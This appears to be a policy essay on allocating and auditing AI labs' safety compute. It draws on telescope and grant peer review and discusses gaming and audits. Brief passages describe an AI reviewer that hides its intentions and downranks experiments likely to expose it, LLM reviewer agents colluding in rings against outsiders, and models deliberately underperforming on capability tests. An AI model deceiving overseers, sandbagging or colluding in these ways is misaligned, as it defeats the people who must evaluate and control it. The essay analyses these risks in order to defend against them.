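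### Does it help to hide the applicants' names?

In dual-anonymous review, applicants and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The best-known evidence for it comes from the Hubble telescope. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) found that proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women in every round from Cycle 11 to Cycle 21. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020) gives the success rates as 23% for men and 19% for women. The Space Telescope Science Institute began hiding names in 2018, and that year women had a higher success rate than men for the first time in 18 years, at 8.7% compared with 8.0%.

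One round is weak evidence, and men were ahead again in the next three, according to the XMM-Newton telescope's part of *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024). The gap had also started to shrink before STScI hid any names. In Cycles 22 to 25, men succeeded 25.1% of the time and women 22.2%, so men's relative advantage had fallen from 21% to 13%. The companion part of *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), on the INTEGRAL telescope, puts the gap at 9.3% with anonymous review, but it also puts the earlier gap at 30%, so its figures may not be comparable with the others. Anonymity probably helped women a little, but much less than the 2018 result suggests.

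Evidence from the reviewers is more convincing. *Gender Systematics in the NRAO Proposal Review System* (2021) cites a study of Hubble reviewing in which Johnson and Kirk found that male reviewers ranked women's proposals lower before the change but not after it.

Newcomers seem to have gained the most. The XMM-Newton analysis reports that the success rate of early-career scientists rose from about 5% to about 30%, and that there were many more first-time lead investigators. A 30% success rate would be far above the overall rate in 2018, so the figure may be newcomers' share of the winning proposals, which would still be a large change.

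A safety panel could expect a similar benefit, since researchers outside the big labs may have good ideas but no reputation. But alignment is a small field, so reviewers would often guess who had written a proposal. A plan to study an unreleased model would also reveal which company it came from. The panel would also have one legitimate reason to consider names, because some experiments are safe only if a team with good security runs them. It could first rank the proposals without names and then check the teams behind the winners.

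### What if the applicants did the reviewing?

Merrifield and Saari were worried about the workload of telescope committees and astronomers who repeatedly avoided serving on them. Under their design, now called distributed peer review, each applicant must rank some of the other applicants' proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. To encourage careful work, an applicant whose rankings match the consensus gets a small bonus for their own proposal.

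Gemini, which has large telescopes in Hawaii and Chile, tried the method in 2014 with applicants from Canada. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports that the applicants' grades correlated somewhat with the regular committee's, and that applicants and committee agreed on the weakest proposals. The trial couldn't show whether they would have agreed on the best ones, because the teams with the committee's highest grades hadn't taken part. Some applicants declined because they thought ten proposals were too many to review. Gemini later used distributed review for its rapid programme, which can take up to 10% of the observing time, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). ESO then adopted it for part of its regular programme, as Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues describe in *The First Results of Distributed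 Peer Review at ESO Show Promising Outcomes* (2023). According to ESO's *The Proposal Evaluation Interface* (2025), the observatory rejects proposals from applicants who deliver their reviews late.

By far the largest test of distributed review has been at ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, which moved most of its proposals to this system in 2021. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compares five rounds of the new system with eight rounds of panels. In 2019 the panels had 158 members, who assessed an average of 68 proposals each. In 2025 there were 1,106 reviewers, and each proposal got ten reviews. Reviewers rank their ten proposals without meeting.

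Carpenter and Corvillón calculated how often two reviewers put the same pair of proposals in the same order. They agreed 56–57% of the time under distributed review, about as often as panel members did before meeting and only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 63–71% after panel discussions, but the NIH experiment shows that agreement within a panel can mean little. Under distributed review, about 26% of proposals received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. The winning proposals covered as wide a range of science as before.

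So distributed review doesn't fix disagreement, but it doesn't seem to make it worse, and it replaces a committee that was becoming impossible to staff. ALMA started hiding applicants' names at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. About a tenth of the written reviews were poor, and a team that gets a poor review learns little about how to improve. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes a sensible test of the method. In 2024 the foundation, a German research funder, ran distributed review alongside a panel in one of its grant competitions and promised to fund the choices of both.

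Safety teams within one lab could adopt distributed review almost immediately. They already know one another's work, and a team that asks for a million GPU-hours can spare someone to read ten proposals. Distributed review would be much harder between companies, because each applicant would be reading its competitors' research plans. Applicants also have reasons to give their rivals low scores, which makes the method easier to manipulate than a panel of outsiders.

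### When should the panel draw lots?

If reviewers can't tell which of two proposals is better, the panel might as well choose by lot. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her colleagues recommend a partial lottery for NIH grants, in which reviewers would remove the weaker proposals and chance would decide among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Swiss National Science Foundation have used lots to choose among proposals.

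*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) gives a separate argument for lotteries. Writing proposals takes time away from research, and the funder uses them only to identify the best ideas. In the paper's model, the effort spent on proposals may be comparable to the value of all the science the programme supports. The waste is worst when there are few awards, because each team then has to outdo many others.

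A simpler contest shows why. Suppose ten equally good teams compete for one award worth 100 days of work, and each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If the other nine teams each spend y days on their proposals, a team that spends x days can expect to gain

100 × x ÷ (x + 9y) − x

All the teams are in the same position, so each spends nine days, and together they spend 90 days competing for an award worth 100. Suppose the panel instead chooses the winner by lot half the time, from all the proposals that are good enough. Extra effort then affects only half of the award, so each team spends 4.5 days and the total falls to 45. The panel will sometimes pick a worse idea this way, but the loss is probably small because reviewers are bad at telling the top proposals apart.

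A panel could decide where to use the lottery by looking at reviewers' rankings. For example, three reviewers might rank five safety proposals when there is enough compute for two.

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average rank | Middle rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4 |
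| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |

The panel funds A and B if it uses each proposal's average rank, and A and C if it uses the middle rank. Both methods are reasonable. The results differ because the third reviewer strongly objected to C, and how low that reviewer placed it affects C's average rank but not its middle rank.

Before drawing lots, the panel should find out why the third reviewer objected to C. If the reviewer noticed that C would produce a more capable model, C has failed the spillover test and should drop out. If the reviewer just finds the approach unpromising, the panel has no good way to choose between B and C. It should fund A, reject D and E, and toss a coin for the second place.

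Larger panels can find the uncertain proposals by leaving out one reviewer at a time and recalculating the averages. In this example, A always wins a place, and D and E never do. B wins when the panel leaves out either of the first two reviewers, and C wins when it leaves out the third. The lottery should include only proposals whose result depends on who reviewed them.

A lottery is a bad way to choose very large projects, though, because losing by chance is much easier to accept when teams can enter again next month. If a full-scale pretraining run would use a whole year of the safety share, the panel should add reviewers or ask for a smaller pilot.

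### Can reviewers decide quickly enough?

Webb's eleven-month process would use up more than half of the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's model. ESO's panels are faster, meeting about 50 days after the deadline, but they met only twice a year during the years Patat studied.

The Gemini Observatory designed its Fast Turnaround programme for this problem. It takes proposals every month, and the applicants review one another's work, so the observatory doesn't have to assemble a committee. *Distributed Peer Review at ESO* (Jerabkova, Patat et al., 2025) reports that ESO also plans to use distributed review for a fast-track channel. A lab could probably go even faster, because GPU-hours don't depend on the weather or the season. Applicants could submit two pages on Monday, rank five other proposals by Thursday and start their experiments the following week.

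Block grants are faster because there are no individual proposals to review. A team gets a quantity of compute for a few months and decides how to use it. *Do funding sources complement or substitute?* describes how governments have moved from block funding towards competition between projects in recent decades, partly to make researchers more accountable. During a slowdown, however, a delay of several months could do more harm than some badly chosen experiments. Block grants also avoid most of the effort that worries Gross and Bergstrom, who also suggest rewarding past results instead of proposals.

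But block grants favour teams that already exist, and a team could drift into capability research without anyone noticing for months. A mixture is probably best. Established safety teams could get most of the hours in three-month blocks, with a review of what they learned before each renewal. A panel would examine the few very large experiments, and perhaps 10% of the hours would go to a monthly competition open to newcomers. If a lab's safety share is 40,000 chips, that 10% is 2.9 million GPU-hours a month, enough for 29 projects of 100,000 hours each.

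AI could speed up the reviewing itself. Ding and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model, compare past proposals for three of the Spallation Neutron Source's instruments. Scoring proposals one at a time produces inconsistent scales, so the model looked at every pair from the same round and chose the better proposal. A formula then used the wins and losses to give each proposal a strength. If one proposal's strength is three times another's, it should win three quarters of their comparisons. Seventy proposals make 2,415 pairs, far too many for people to compare, but the model could compare them all for about $11. One human review of each proposal would cost over $3,800.

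The AI's rankings correlated with the human rankings at between 0.2 and 0.8, typically around 0.6. They were no worse than the human rankings at picking out proposals that later led to publications, though neither clearly separated the productive projects from the unproductive ones. The comparison covers only proposals that human reviewers had accepted, since the others never got any data to publish.

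Two studies explain why it will be hard to show that AI judges proposals better than human reviewers do. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes that two human reviewers' scores often correlate at only 0.2–0.4, which limits how closely anything else can match them. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) adds that there is no gold standard for a proposal's quality. If an AI were better than the experts, a comparison with their scores would count the difference as error.

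AI reviews also can't replace the 8 to 14 reviewers needed for good reliability. The calculations behind that number assume that reviewers make independent mistakes, but ten copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged submissions by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. A model that undervalued unusual ideas would reject them every month, whereas human panels are inconsistent enough that a good proposal may succeed on its second attempt.

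For now, AI is most useful for the routine parts of reviewing. It could check a team's compute arithmetic and flag proposals that it ranks very differently from the human reviewers. Ding and colleagues also used it to measure how similar proposals were, which turned up a revised resubmission and two proposals from different scientists on the same topic. But Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers*, found that older statistical methods matched proposals with experts better than generative AI did.

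Banning AI from the process would require enforcement. In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, had one policy that prohibited reviewers from using language models and another that permitted some use. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers broke rules they had explicitly accepted, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

The AI model that ranks safety proposals might be the same model that some of them aim to test, a problem that doesn't arise with proposals for telescope time. If the model has learned to hide its intentions, it could give the lowest ranks to the experiments most likely to expose this. A panel should therefore use an older model or one from another company, and people should read every proposal that would test a frontier model for deception, however low the AI ranks it.

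## How could applicants, reviewers and companies game the system?

A team knows better than any review panel how many GPU-hours its experiment needs, and a company knows better than any regulator what its chips ran last week. An allocation system relies on both to tell the truth, even when lying would benefit them. Telescope committees and research funders have long experience with applicants who exaggerate and some with reviewers who favour their friends, but almost none with institutions that would prefer not to use their allocation at all.

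### Applicants who exaggerate and multiply

Whether applicants benefit from asking for too much depends on how requests are judged. If a panel routinely cuts every request by 30%, a team that needs 100,000 GPU-hours will ask for 143,000, and teams that ask honestly will end up short. Hubble's reviewers accept or reject each request without cutting it. This removes the motive to pad, because padding only makes a project look less worthwhile for the telescope time it requests.

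Webb gives each panel hours in proportion to its applicants' requests, which also gives applicants a reason to inflate requests to win more hours for their field. Suppose two fields each request 5,000 hours and split 800, so each gets 400. If everyone in one field doubles their request, that field gets 533 hours and the other gets 267. Hundreds of astronomers are unlikely to coordinate on this. But a lab might have only three safety teams, each treated as a field, and any team leader could inflate a request alone. A lab should therefore set each team's pool before it sees the requests.

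Applicants can exploit reviewers' inconsistency by splitting one project into several proposals. A mid-sized Webb proposal had about a one in 14 chance in Cycle 5. If a team submits three near-copies and different reviewers judge each one independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in five. A partial lottery makes splitting even more attractive, because every copy that reviewers consider good enough gets its own entry in the draw.

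According to *Proposing observations with ALMA*, guidance from NAOJ, the Japanese partner in the ALMA telescope, more teams have been submitting several proposals with nearly the same scientific goals. ALMA discourages this and may change its policy if the trend continues. The Space Telescope Science Institute is stricter. Under its *JWST Key Policies*, staff look for proposals with nearly the same team, goals and targets before review, and the institute may reject them all in egregious cases. Staff search across subjects and request sizes, which makes sense because a team that wants several independent chances has to send its proposals to different sets of reviewers. A safety panel could run the same check, and should allow each project only one lottery ticket.

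Relabelling is harder to catch. When a funder announces a priority, applicants redescribe their work to fit it, and AI may make this easier. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimated from word patterns how much AI had contributed to American grant proposals. Proposals by the same applicant tended to be closer to what the agency had funded the year before when they relied more on AI. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher than low use, but there was no such link at the National Science Foundation.

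These are correlations, and the proposals came from just two universities. But when Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite older abstracts without changing their content, the measured similarity hardly changed, which suggests that the ideas are converging as well as the wording. A safety panel with the same tastes would keep funding relabeled versions of last year's agenda. It could instead ask each team which result would make developers act differently, since a team can't answer that by changing its proposal's title.

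### What happens when proposals cost nothing to write?

Until recently, the work of writing proposals limited how many a person could submit. NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each lead investigator.

Few applicants go that far, but the number of applications is rising almost everywhere. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders by Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute. SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing* gives numbers for the European Innovation Council's Transition grants, which help researchers turn results into products. STScI received 3,639 proposals for the Webb telescope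 in Cycle 6, up from 2,935 a year earlier, and ESO (2025) published figures for its latest full call for telescope proposals.

| Programme | Period | Increase in proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 research funders, on average | 2022 to 2025 | 57% |
| Marie Curie fellowships | 2022 to 2025 | 142% |
| European Innovation Council Transition grants | 2023 to 2025 | 138% |
| Webb telescope | Cycle 5 to Cycle 6 | 24% |
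| European Southern Observatory | Period 117, against earlier periods | about 40% |

The last figure probably overstates the growth, because that call covered a full year of observing instead of about half. Rees and Wilsdon also say that nobody can yet tell how much of the general increase AI has caused. Growth seems to be speeding up in 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

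The proposals are also getting better, or at least better written. Only 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. This makes it harder for funders to choose, because reviewers are fairly good at rejecting weak proposals but bad at choosing among strong ones. Rees and Wilsdon expect funders to make largely arbitrary choices.

Some funders have tried to ban AI-written proposals. NIH doesn't accept applications that AI has substantially developed, and it can end a grant if it finds out later. Rees and Wilsdon call such bans impossible to enforce, which may be too strong. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), people correctly sorted all 32 one-page project plans into human and AI work. But the AI plans came from mid-2025 models, and nobody had edited them to hide their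 origin. STScI instead lets applicants use AI if they say how they used it, and disqualifies those who don't disclose it, but it still has to detect the undisclosed use.

AI screening could make the problem worse. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that AI had rejected half the proposals in a British cybersecurity competition before any person read them. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human reviewers rated human and AI plans about equally, but two AI reviewers scored the AI plans about one point higher out of five. If AI does the first cut, it may reject some proposals because researchers wrote them without AI.

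Limits on the number of applications are more promising, though they have drawbacks. The European Research Council tightened its rules on resubmission in April 2026, and just over 1,000 researchers signed a protest within three days of its publication, according to Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule*. They argued that many breakthroughs the council funded had come after earlier rejections. They have a point, because inconsistent reviewers will often reject a good proposal the first time.

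Another remedy is to make applicants share the reviewing. STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* says leaders of Cycle 6 proposals may have to review in Cycle 7 or find a teammate who will. If distributed review required ten reviews for each proposal submitted, a team that submitted 40 would owe 400 reviews. That would strongly deter mass submissions as long as people write the reviews themselves.

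Rees and Wilsdon would rather judge applicants by their teams and past research than by their proposals. This would certainly make a well-written AI proposal less valuable, but it would also undo much of what anonymous review seems to have achieved for newcomers. Alignment is also too young a field for most good researchers to have a long record.

A lab would probably do better to limit the total hours each team may request in a round than to limit the number of proposals. A team allowed to request 300,000 GPU-hours could ask for them in one proposal or ten, and padding one request would leave less for the others. The limit has to apply to people, not AI agents, or a team could raise its allowance by starting more agents. Funders don't seem to have combined these two rules. ESO (2026) caps each request in its new fast-track channel at 30 hours of telescope time, which doesn't by itself stop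 a team from making many requests.

### Reviewers with something to gain

Under distributed review, applicants judge their own competitors. In an experiment published in 2016, Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing tested how competition affects such judgements, using art instead of science. More competition led to more self-serving reviews and more disagreement, according to the summary in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018). *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) quotes the experimenters' conclusion that strategic reviewing "reduces the fairness of evaluations and the consensus among referees". The experiment did not measure how often safety researchers would mark down a rival, but they would have the same motive, and it would grow stronger as compute became scarcer.

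A reviewer usually gains very little by marking down a single rival, because the freed place may go to someone else. Suppose seven proposals just missed out, including the reviewer's own. Knocking out a winner gives the reviewer a one in seven chance of taking the place. If two of the reviewer's allies also have one proposal each among the seven, the group's chance is three in seven, with the same risk of getting caught.

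*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why alliances encourage sabotage. The team simulated thousands of machine-learning conferences whose authors also review. Reviewers marked rivals down 10% of the time when everybody could submit the same number of papers. When authors with higher past scores could submit more, that rate rose to 61%, and the loss in the total value of accepted papers rose from 1.5% to 13.5%. Real researchers have consciences and reputations, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. The comparison is still a good reason not to base a safety team's next allowance on the scores its competitors give it.

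Reviewers can also form collusion rings, whose members arrange to review one another's papers and praise them regardless of quality. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) cites reports from 2020 and 2021 that rings were becoming more common at major computer science conferences. These conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, so members of a ring bid for each other's papers.

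Collusion rings are hard to catch. Jecmen and Shah (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tried existing fraud-detection methods on two realistic sets of bids and concluded that they couldn't find rings effectively. Organisers can make collusion harder by requiring each reviewer to bid on at least 20 papers, more than a typical ring submits. They can also ignore bids and assign papers at random. In a simulated conference with 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 71% of its papers accepted through collusion when the organisers granted 30% of allies' bids, compared with 0.24% when they assigned papers at random.

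Random assignment works much less well in a small field. What matters is the expected number of allies among a proposal's reviewers:

E = R × m ÷ (A − 1)

where R is the number of reviewers per proposal, m the number of allies and A the size of the pool. Suppose a lab has 40 safety researchers, each proposal gets five reviews, and an applicant has four allies. E is 5 × 4 ÷ 39, or 0.51, and the chance of getting at least one ally is 44%. For the ring of 20 in the pool of 10,000, it is under 1%.

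A small panel could also drop each proposal's highest and lowest scores before averaging. In simulated pools of 50, this removed 31% of a ring's advantage. But the lowest score may reflect a reviewer's concern about spillover, so reviewers should report such concerns separately from their scores.

Replacing people with AI agents wouldn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues also had language models play the game. Agents built on a DeepSeek model marked down outsiders' papers at 75% of opportunities when they belonged to a ring, compared with 12% when they didn't. Ring members told to count only their own papers, not their allies', still marked down outsiders' papers 39% of the time. Agents built on a Qwen model showed a smaller gap in the same direction. A lab that gives each safety team its own AI reviewer could therefore get more partisan reviews than it expects.

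### Can a rule remove the motive?

*Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) calls a selection rule impartial if the scores you give can't affect your own chance of winning. According to *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016), a popular way to achieve this is to divide the applicants into groups and have each group judge only proposals from outside it.

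Suppose six teams, A to F, apply for two equal blocks of compute. The organiser randomly puts A, C and E in one group and B, D and F in the other. Each group ranks the other's proposals, and the top proposal in each group gets a block. Team A can unfairly rank B last, but that only helps D or F. Whether A wins depends only on how B, D and F rank it against C and E.

The rule loses quality when the best proposals land in the same group. Say A and B are worth 10 each and the other four are worth 5 each. A well-informed panel would fund A and B, for a total of 20. The draw puts them in the same group two times in five, and then one of them loses to a proposal worth 5. With honest reviewers, the average total is

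0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 = 18

so the rule costs 10% of the value.

The loss can be larger when a group picks one of its own members by nomination, the case *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) studies. If everyone must nominate someone, no impartial rule can guarantee a winner with more than three quarters as many nominations, on average, as the most popular member. One rule that considers the members in random order guarantees between 7/12 and 2/3. These are worst cases, and the loss generally shrinks when there are more awards, because the best proposals then spread more evenly across the groups. For a lab that gives out dozens of allocations a month, the loss would probably be small compared with the damage from ordinary disagreement among reviewers.

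Impartial rules don't stop collusion, because two applicants in different groups can still promise to rank each other first. The rules also give reviewers no incentive to read carefully, because their rankings don't affect their own applications.

The National Science Foundation tried to encourage careful reviewing in its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme by making an applicant's chances depend partly on how well their reviews matched other people's. Merrifield and Saari's design for telescopes has a similar bonus. Such a bonus discourages obviously unfair scores, but it also gives reviewers a reason to guess the consensus. On a safety panel, a reviewer who saw a danger that everyone else had missed would lose points for mentioning it. For safety panels, dividing applicants into groups seems better, with occasional checks for lazy reviews.

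### Companies that don't want the allocation

An astronomer who wins 40 hours on the Webb telescope wants the data and will try hard not to waste any of that time. A company that must use 25% of its compute for safety may see most of that as a burden, so its incentives are nearly the reverse. It exaggerates how much safety research it has done, whereas the astronomer exaggerates how much time the project needs. Peer review offers little protection against this because it is designed to choose among people who are eager to do the work. No government has yet enforced a compute quota on a frontier lab, so the remedies below rest more on argument than experience.

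The most obvious method is to count capability research as safety research. Dean and Larsen point out that this needs no explicit deception. Staff have to classify a huge number of jobs, many of which could reasonably be counted as either, and they know which total their managers are worried about. Suppose the doubtful jobs use 10% of a company's compute and half of them are really safety research. If staff count all of these jobs as safety research, the company will report a safety share of 25% when the true figure is 20%. Dean and Larsen would make companies state that they haven't misclassified capability work, and publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the exempt category.

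A company could also meet the quota with its worst chips. Suppose it has 500,000 new chips and 500,000 old ones that are a quarter as fast. If the law counts plain GPU-hours, 250,000 old chips make up 25% of the total, but they do the work of 62,500 new chips, which is 10% of the company's capacity. Dean and Larsen propose a remedy, which is to convert all chips to a common unit and publish the conversion ratios. Even with a fair ratio, old chips can be less useful than the ratio implies, because some have too little memory to run a frontier model well. A regulator could require the safety share to have roughly the same mix of chips as the rest of the company.

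Low-value work is harder to prevent. A company could run the same pre-release test a hundred times, or favour projects that look good in a press release. All of this would be safety research on good chips, so an auditor who checked the label would have to approve it. The best remedy is probably to give the hours to people who want the results. A company's own safety researchers often do, even when its executives don't, and so do the outside nonprofits to which the AI Futures Project would let companies donate compute. Once these people control the hours, the problem becomes much more like the astronomers' problem, and the usual remedies for inflated requests and traded favours start to apply.

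Limits on a lab's own chips also achieve less if somebody else's chips can do the work. An outside firm might generate training data with its own models and sell it to the lab. The AI Futures Project would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data. This would rule out ordinary purchases, but joint ventures and shared owners could make it hard to say who is outside the lab. A safer rule would count any compute used for a lab's benefit towards that lab's total, whoever owns the chips.

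Customer data creates a similar loophole inside the company. Every conversation with a customer uses compute that counts as external inference, but the company may later train on the transcript. Under a 70% minimum for external inference, if a tenth of that compute produces training data, that is 7% of the company's total, more than the 5% left for all capability research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company before a slowdown, customer service that feeds back into training takes 2% of compute, and they add it to the 64% for capability research to get 66%. The AI Futures Project's proposed complete ban is simpler to state, but it would also stop companies from using complaints to fix harmless faults.

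The last method matters only when a rule depends on how capable the models are. If a higher test score brings a tighter cap, a company has a reason to make its model do badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any ability it already has. They could also use AI to search the company's research records for training meant to lower the model's scores. Some tests should be private, so nobody can prepare for them. Auditors could also look at how the company uses the model, since a poor score for AI research isn't credible if staff let the model run their experiments all day.

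### Which rules are hardest to game?

| Rule | What it is good at preventing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capability research | Large training runs beyond the limit | Mislabelled work, and work done elsewhere |
| Minimum safety share | Spending nothing on safety | Old chips and worthless projects |
| Competitive proposals | Worthless projects, if the applicants want the results | Inflated requests and traded favours |
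| Publication | Secret capability gains from safety compute | Halfhearted research |
| Penalties for misreporting | False figures | Bad work that a company reports accurately |

A cap on capability research is harder to game than a minimum for safety research if the law counts everything as capability research unless the company can show otherwise. The company then has to argue for each exemption, and it will complain if an auditor wrongly refuses one. With a minimum, the company can label almost any activity as safety research and wait for an objection. Corruption is easier to catch under compute rules than under risk assessments, as the AI Futures Project argues, because violations are more clear-cut. This holds for rules about how many chips a company uses, but much less for rules about what it uses them for.

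Penalties help enforce all the other rules, but they have to be large. Suppose a company gains $500 million a year by disguising 5% of its compute and has a one in five chance of getting caught. A fine has to exceed $2.5 billion to make cheating unprofitable. If whistleblower protection raises the chance to one in two, the threshold falls to $1 billion. The AI Futures Project suggests that with harsh enough penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute.

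Dean and Larsen would first have companies report the figures in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers much more carefully once a false one could get them into trouble. This would help most with convenient misclassification that nobody intends as fraud, and less with a determined executive or a group of managers hiding their actions from the board.

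A sensible law would combine a broad cap on capability research, a minimum number of compute hours for safety that researchers compete for, publication by default, and heavy penalties for reporting false figures. A company that resented the law could still assign too few engineers to its safety teams, and those hours would produce very little. The law could discourage this by letting outside researchers claim any hours the company's teams leave unused.

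## How could outsiders check that the compute was used as allocated?

Scientific facilities can use records they already keep to check how researchers used their allotted time. The Webb telescope's operator knows how long each team observed, and the images show what the telescope was pointing at. Researchers also publish their results, because they wanted the time to produce papers.

An AI company keeps the logs of its own chip use, and a false entry could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to it. Once a safety experiment ends, outsiders cannot tell that it took place unless the company publishes it. Even then, they can rarely tell from the paper whether the experiment used 10,000 GPU-hours or a million.

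### Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures

The most detailed proposal for checking a lab is the Verified Compute Allocation Disclosure (VCAD), a regular, independently audited public statement of how the lab used its compute. Lifland made the general case for it, and Dean and Larsen worked out the steps.

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, chip type and time. For a research job, the entry also includes the owner, the code, the datasets and links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer service, it includes the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the conversation is later used for training. Without the links, if a researcher started an AI agent that then started forty experiments, an auditor couldn't trace those experiments back to the researcher.

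The log also includes transcripts of customer conversations, except those under zero-data-retention contracts, for which the company keeps no copy. A capability team could route its work through an account with such a contract and have it counted as serving customers. Suppose customers get 51% of compute, as in Dean and Larsen's example of a company after a slowdown, and a third of that falls under these contracts. Auditors then couldn't read the output of 17% of the company's compute, which is more than the 15% that Dean and Larsen would allow for capability research.

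Next the company converts its chips to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. No single conversion ratio is right, because a chip that is twice as fast as another at training may be three times as fast at answering customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 fast chips, which it uses for capability research, and 100,000 slow ones, which it uses for customers. Capability research gets 67% of the company's compute if a fast chip counts as two slow ones, and 75% if it counts as three.

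AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, using the broad definition discussed earlier. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, chips that are down and new racks that haven't started work. Dean and Larsen's example company has 7% of its compute idle. For a company with a million H100s, that is about 610 million GPU-hours a year, more than the roughly 350 million it took to train one of the largest models of 2025. Auditors should check the idle estimate against the electricity meters, since busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

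The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Along with the percentages, it explains its method, lists possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimates the error rate. It also describes about 30 projects drawn at random from the research it doesn't count as capability work. Lifland considers the auditing essential and the publication desirable. Competitors who can see that a company has slowed down may also be more willing to follow.

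Lifland also argues that almost any slowdown short of switching the chips off needs this kind of check, even if the rule never mentions compute. To enforce a waiting period for new models, an auditor has to confirm that no job inside the company is using the restricted model. The auditor also has to confirm that the company isn't doing AI research with a publicly available model, its own or a competitor's, and bringing the results back in. A rule that only requires monitoring of AI agents needs the same check, because a company could turn the monitoring off on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

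Dean and Larsen published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail. They argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under much more pressure to cheat than a simple reporting rule. They list seven ways to attack it, and their diagram places five of them at the point where jobs become log entries. The other two are using outside compute and mislabelling capability research. They think additional measures could let auditors keep the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

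Whether that is good enough depends on the cap. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21% for capability research. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model of the takeoff period, it would progress 18% faster than the cap is meant to allow. With a 5% cap, it could be using 11% and progress 48% faster. A very tight cap therefore needs much better auditing than a moderate one.

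### How many projects does an auditor have to read?

Suppose a company misuses 5% of the compute it labels as safety research, and an auditor examines 30 projects. The auditor draws them in proportion to compute, so a project with twice as many GPU-hours is twice as likely to come up. Each draw has a 95% chance of landing on honest work, and the chance that all 30 do is

0.95³⁰ = 0.21

So the auditor sees none of the misuse about 21% of the time. It takes 59 projects to bring that below 5%.

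| Share of safety compute misused | Chance that 30 projects miss it | Projects needed to bring that below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |

A sample of 30 is quite good for catching large-scale cheating. If safety research gets 25% of all compute and a company secretly uses a fifth of that for capabilities, the auditor will almost certainly come across some of the diverted compute.

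Outsiders are much more likely to find a hidden training run if they sample projects in proportion to the compute each one uses. If a company has 1,000 safety projects and hides among them a training run that uses 5% of the safety compute, 30 draws made this way would find it 79% of the time, compared with 3% if every project were equally likely to be drawn.

Repeating the audits also helps. An auditor who checks 30 projects every two weeks checks 780 a year, and would almost certainly find misuse even if only 1% of projects misused their compute. If each check takes a day and a half, the work would take four or five full-time staff, which is affordable for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips.

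These figures assume that the auditor recognises misuse every time they see it. If the auditor sees through only half of the cover stories, checking 30 projects will miss 5% misuse 47% of the time, and getting that below 5% takes 119 projects. Repeating the audit also helps less than the calculation suggests, because an auditor who believed a cover story in January will probably believe it again in June. Almost anyone can write a paragraph that makes a training experiment sound like safety research, so the auditor needs the code, the data and someone to question.

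Sampling is also much better for detecting misuse than for measuring it. If one project in a sample of 30 is capability research, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. The auditor should then read many more projects before a regulator sets a fine.

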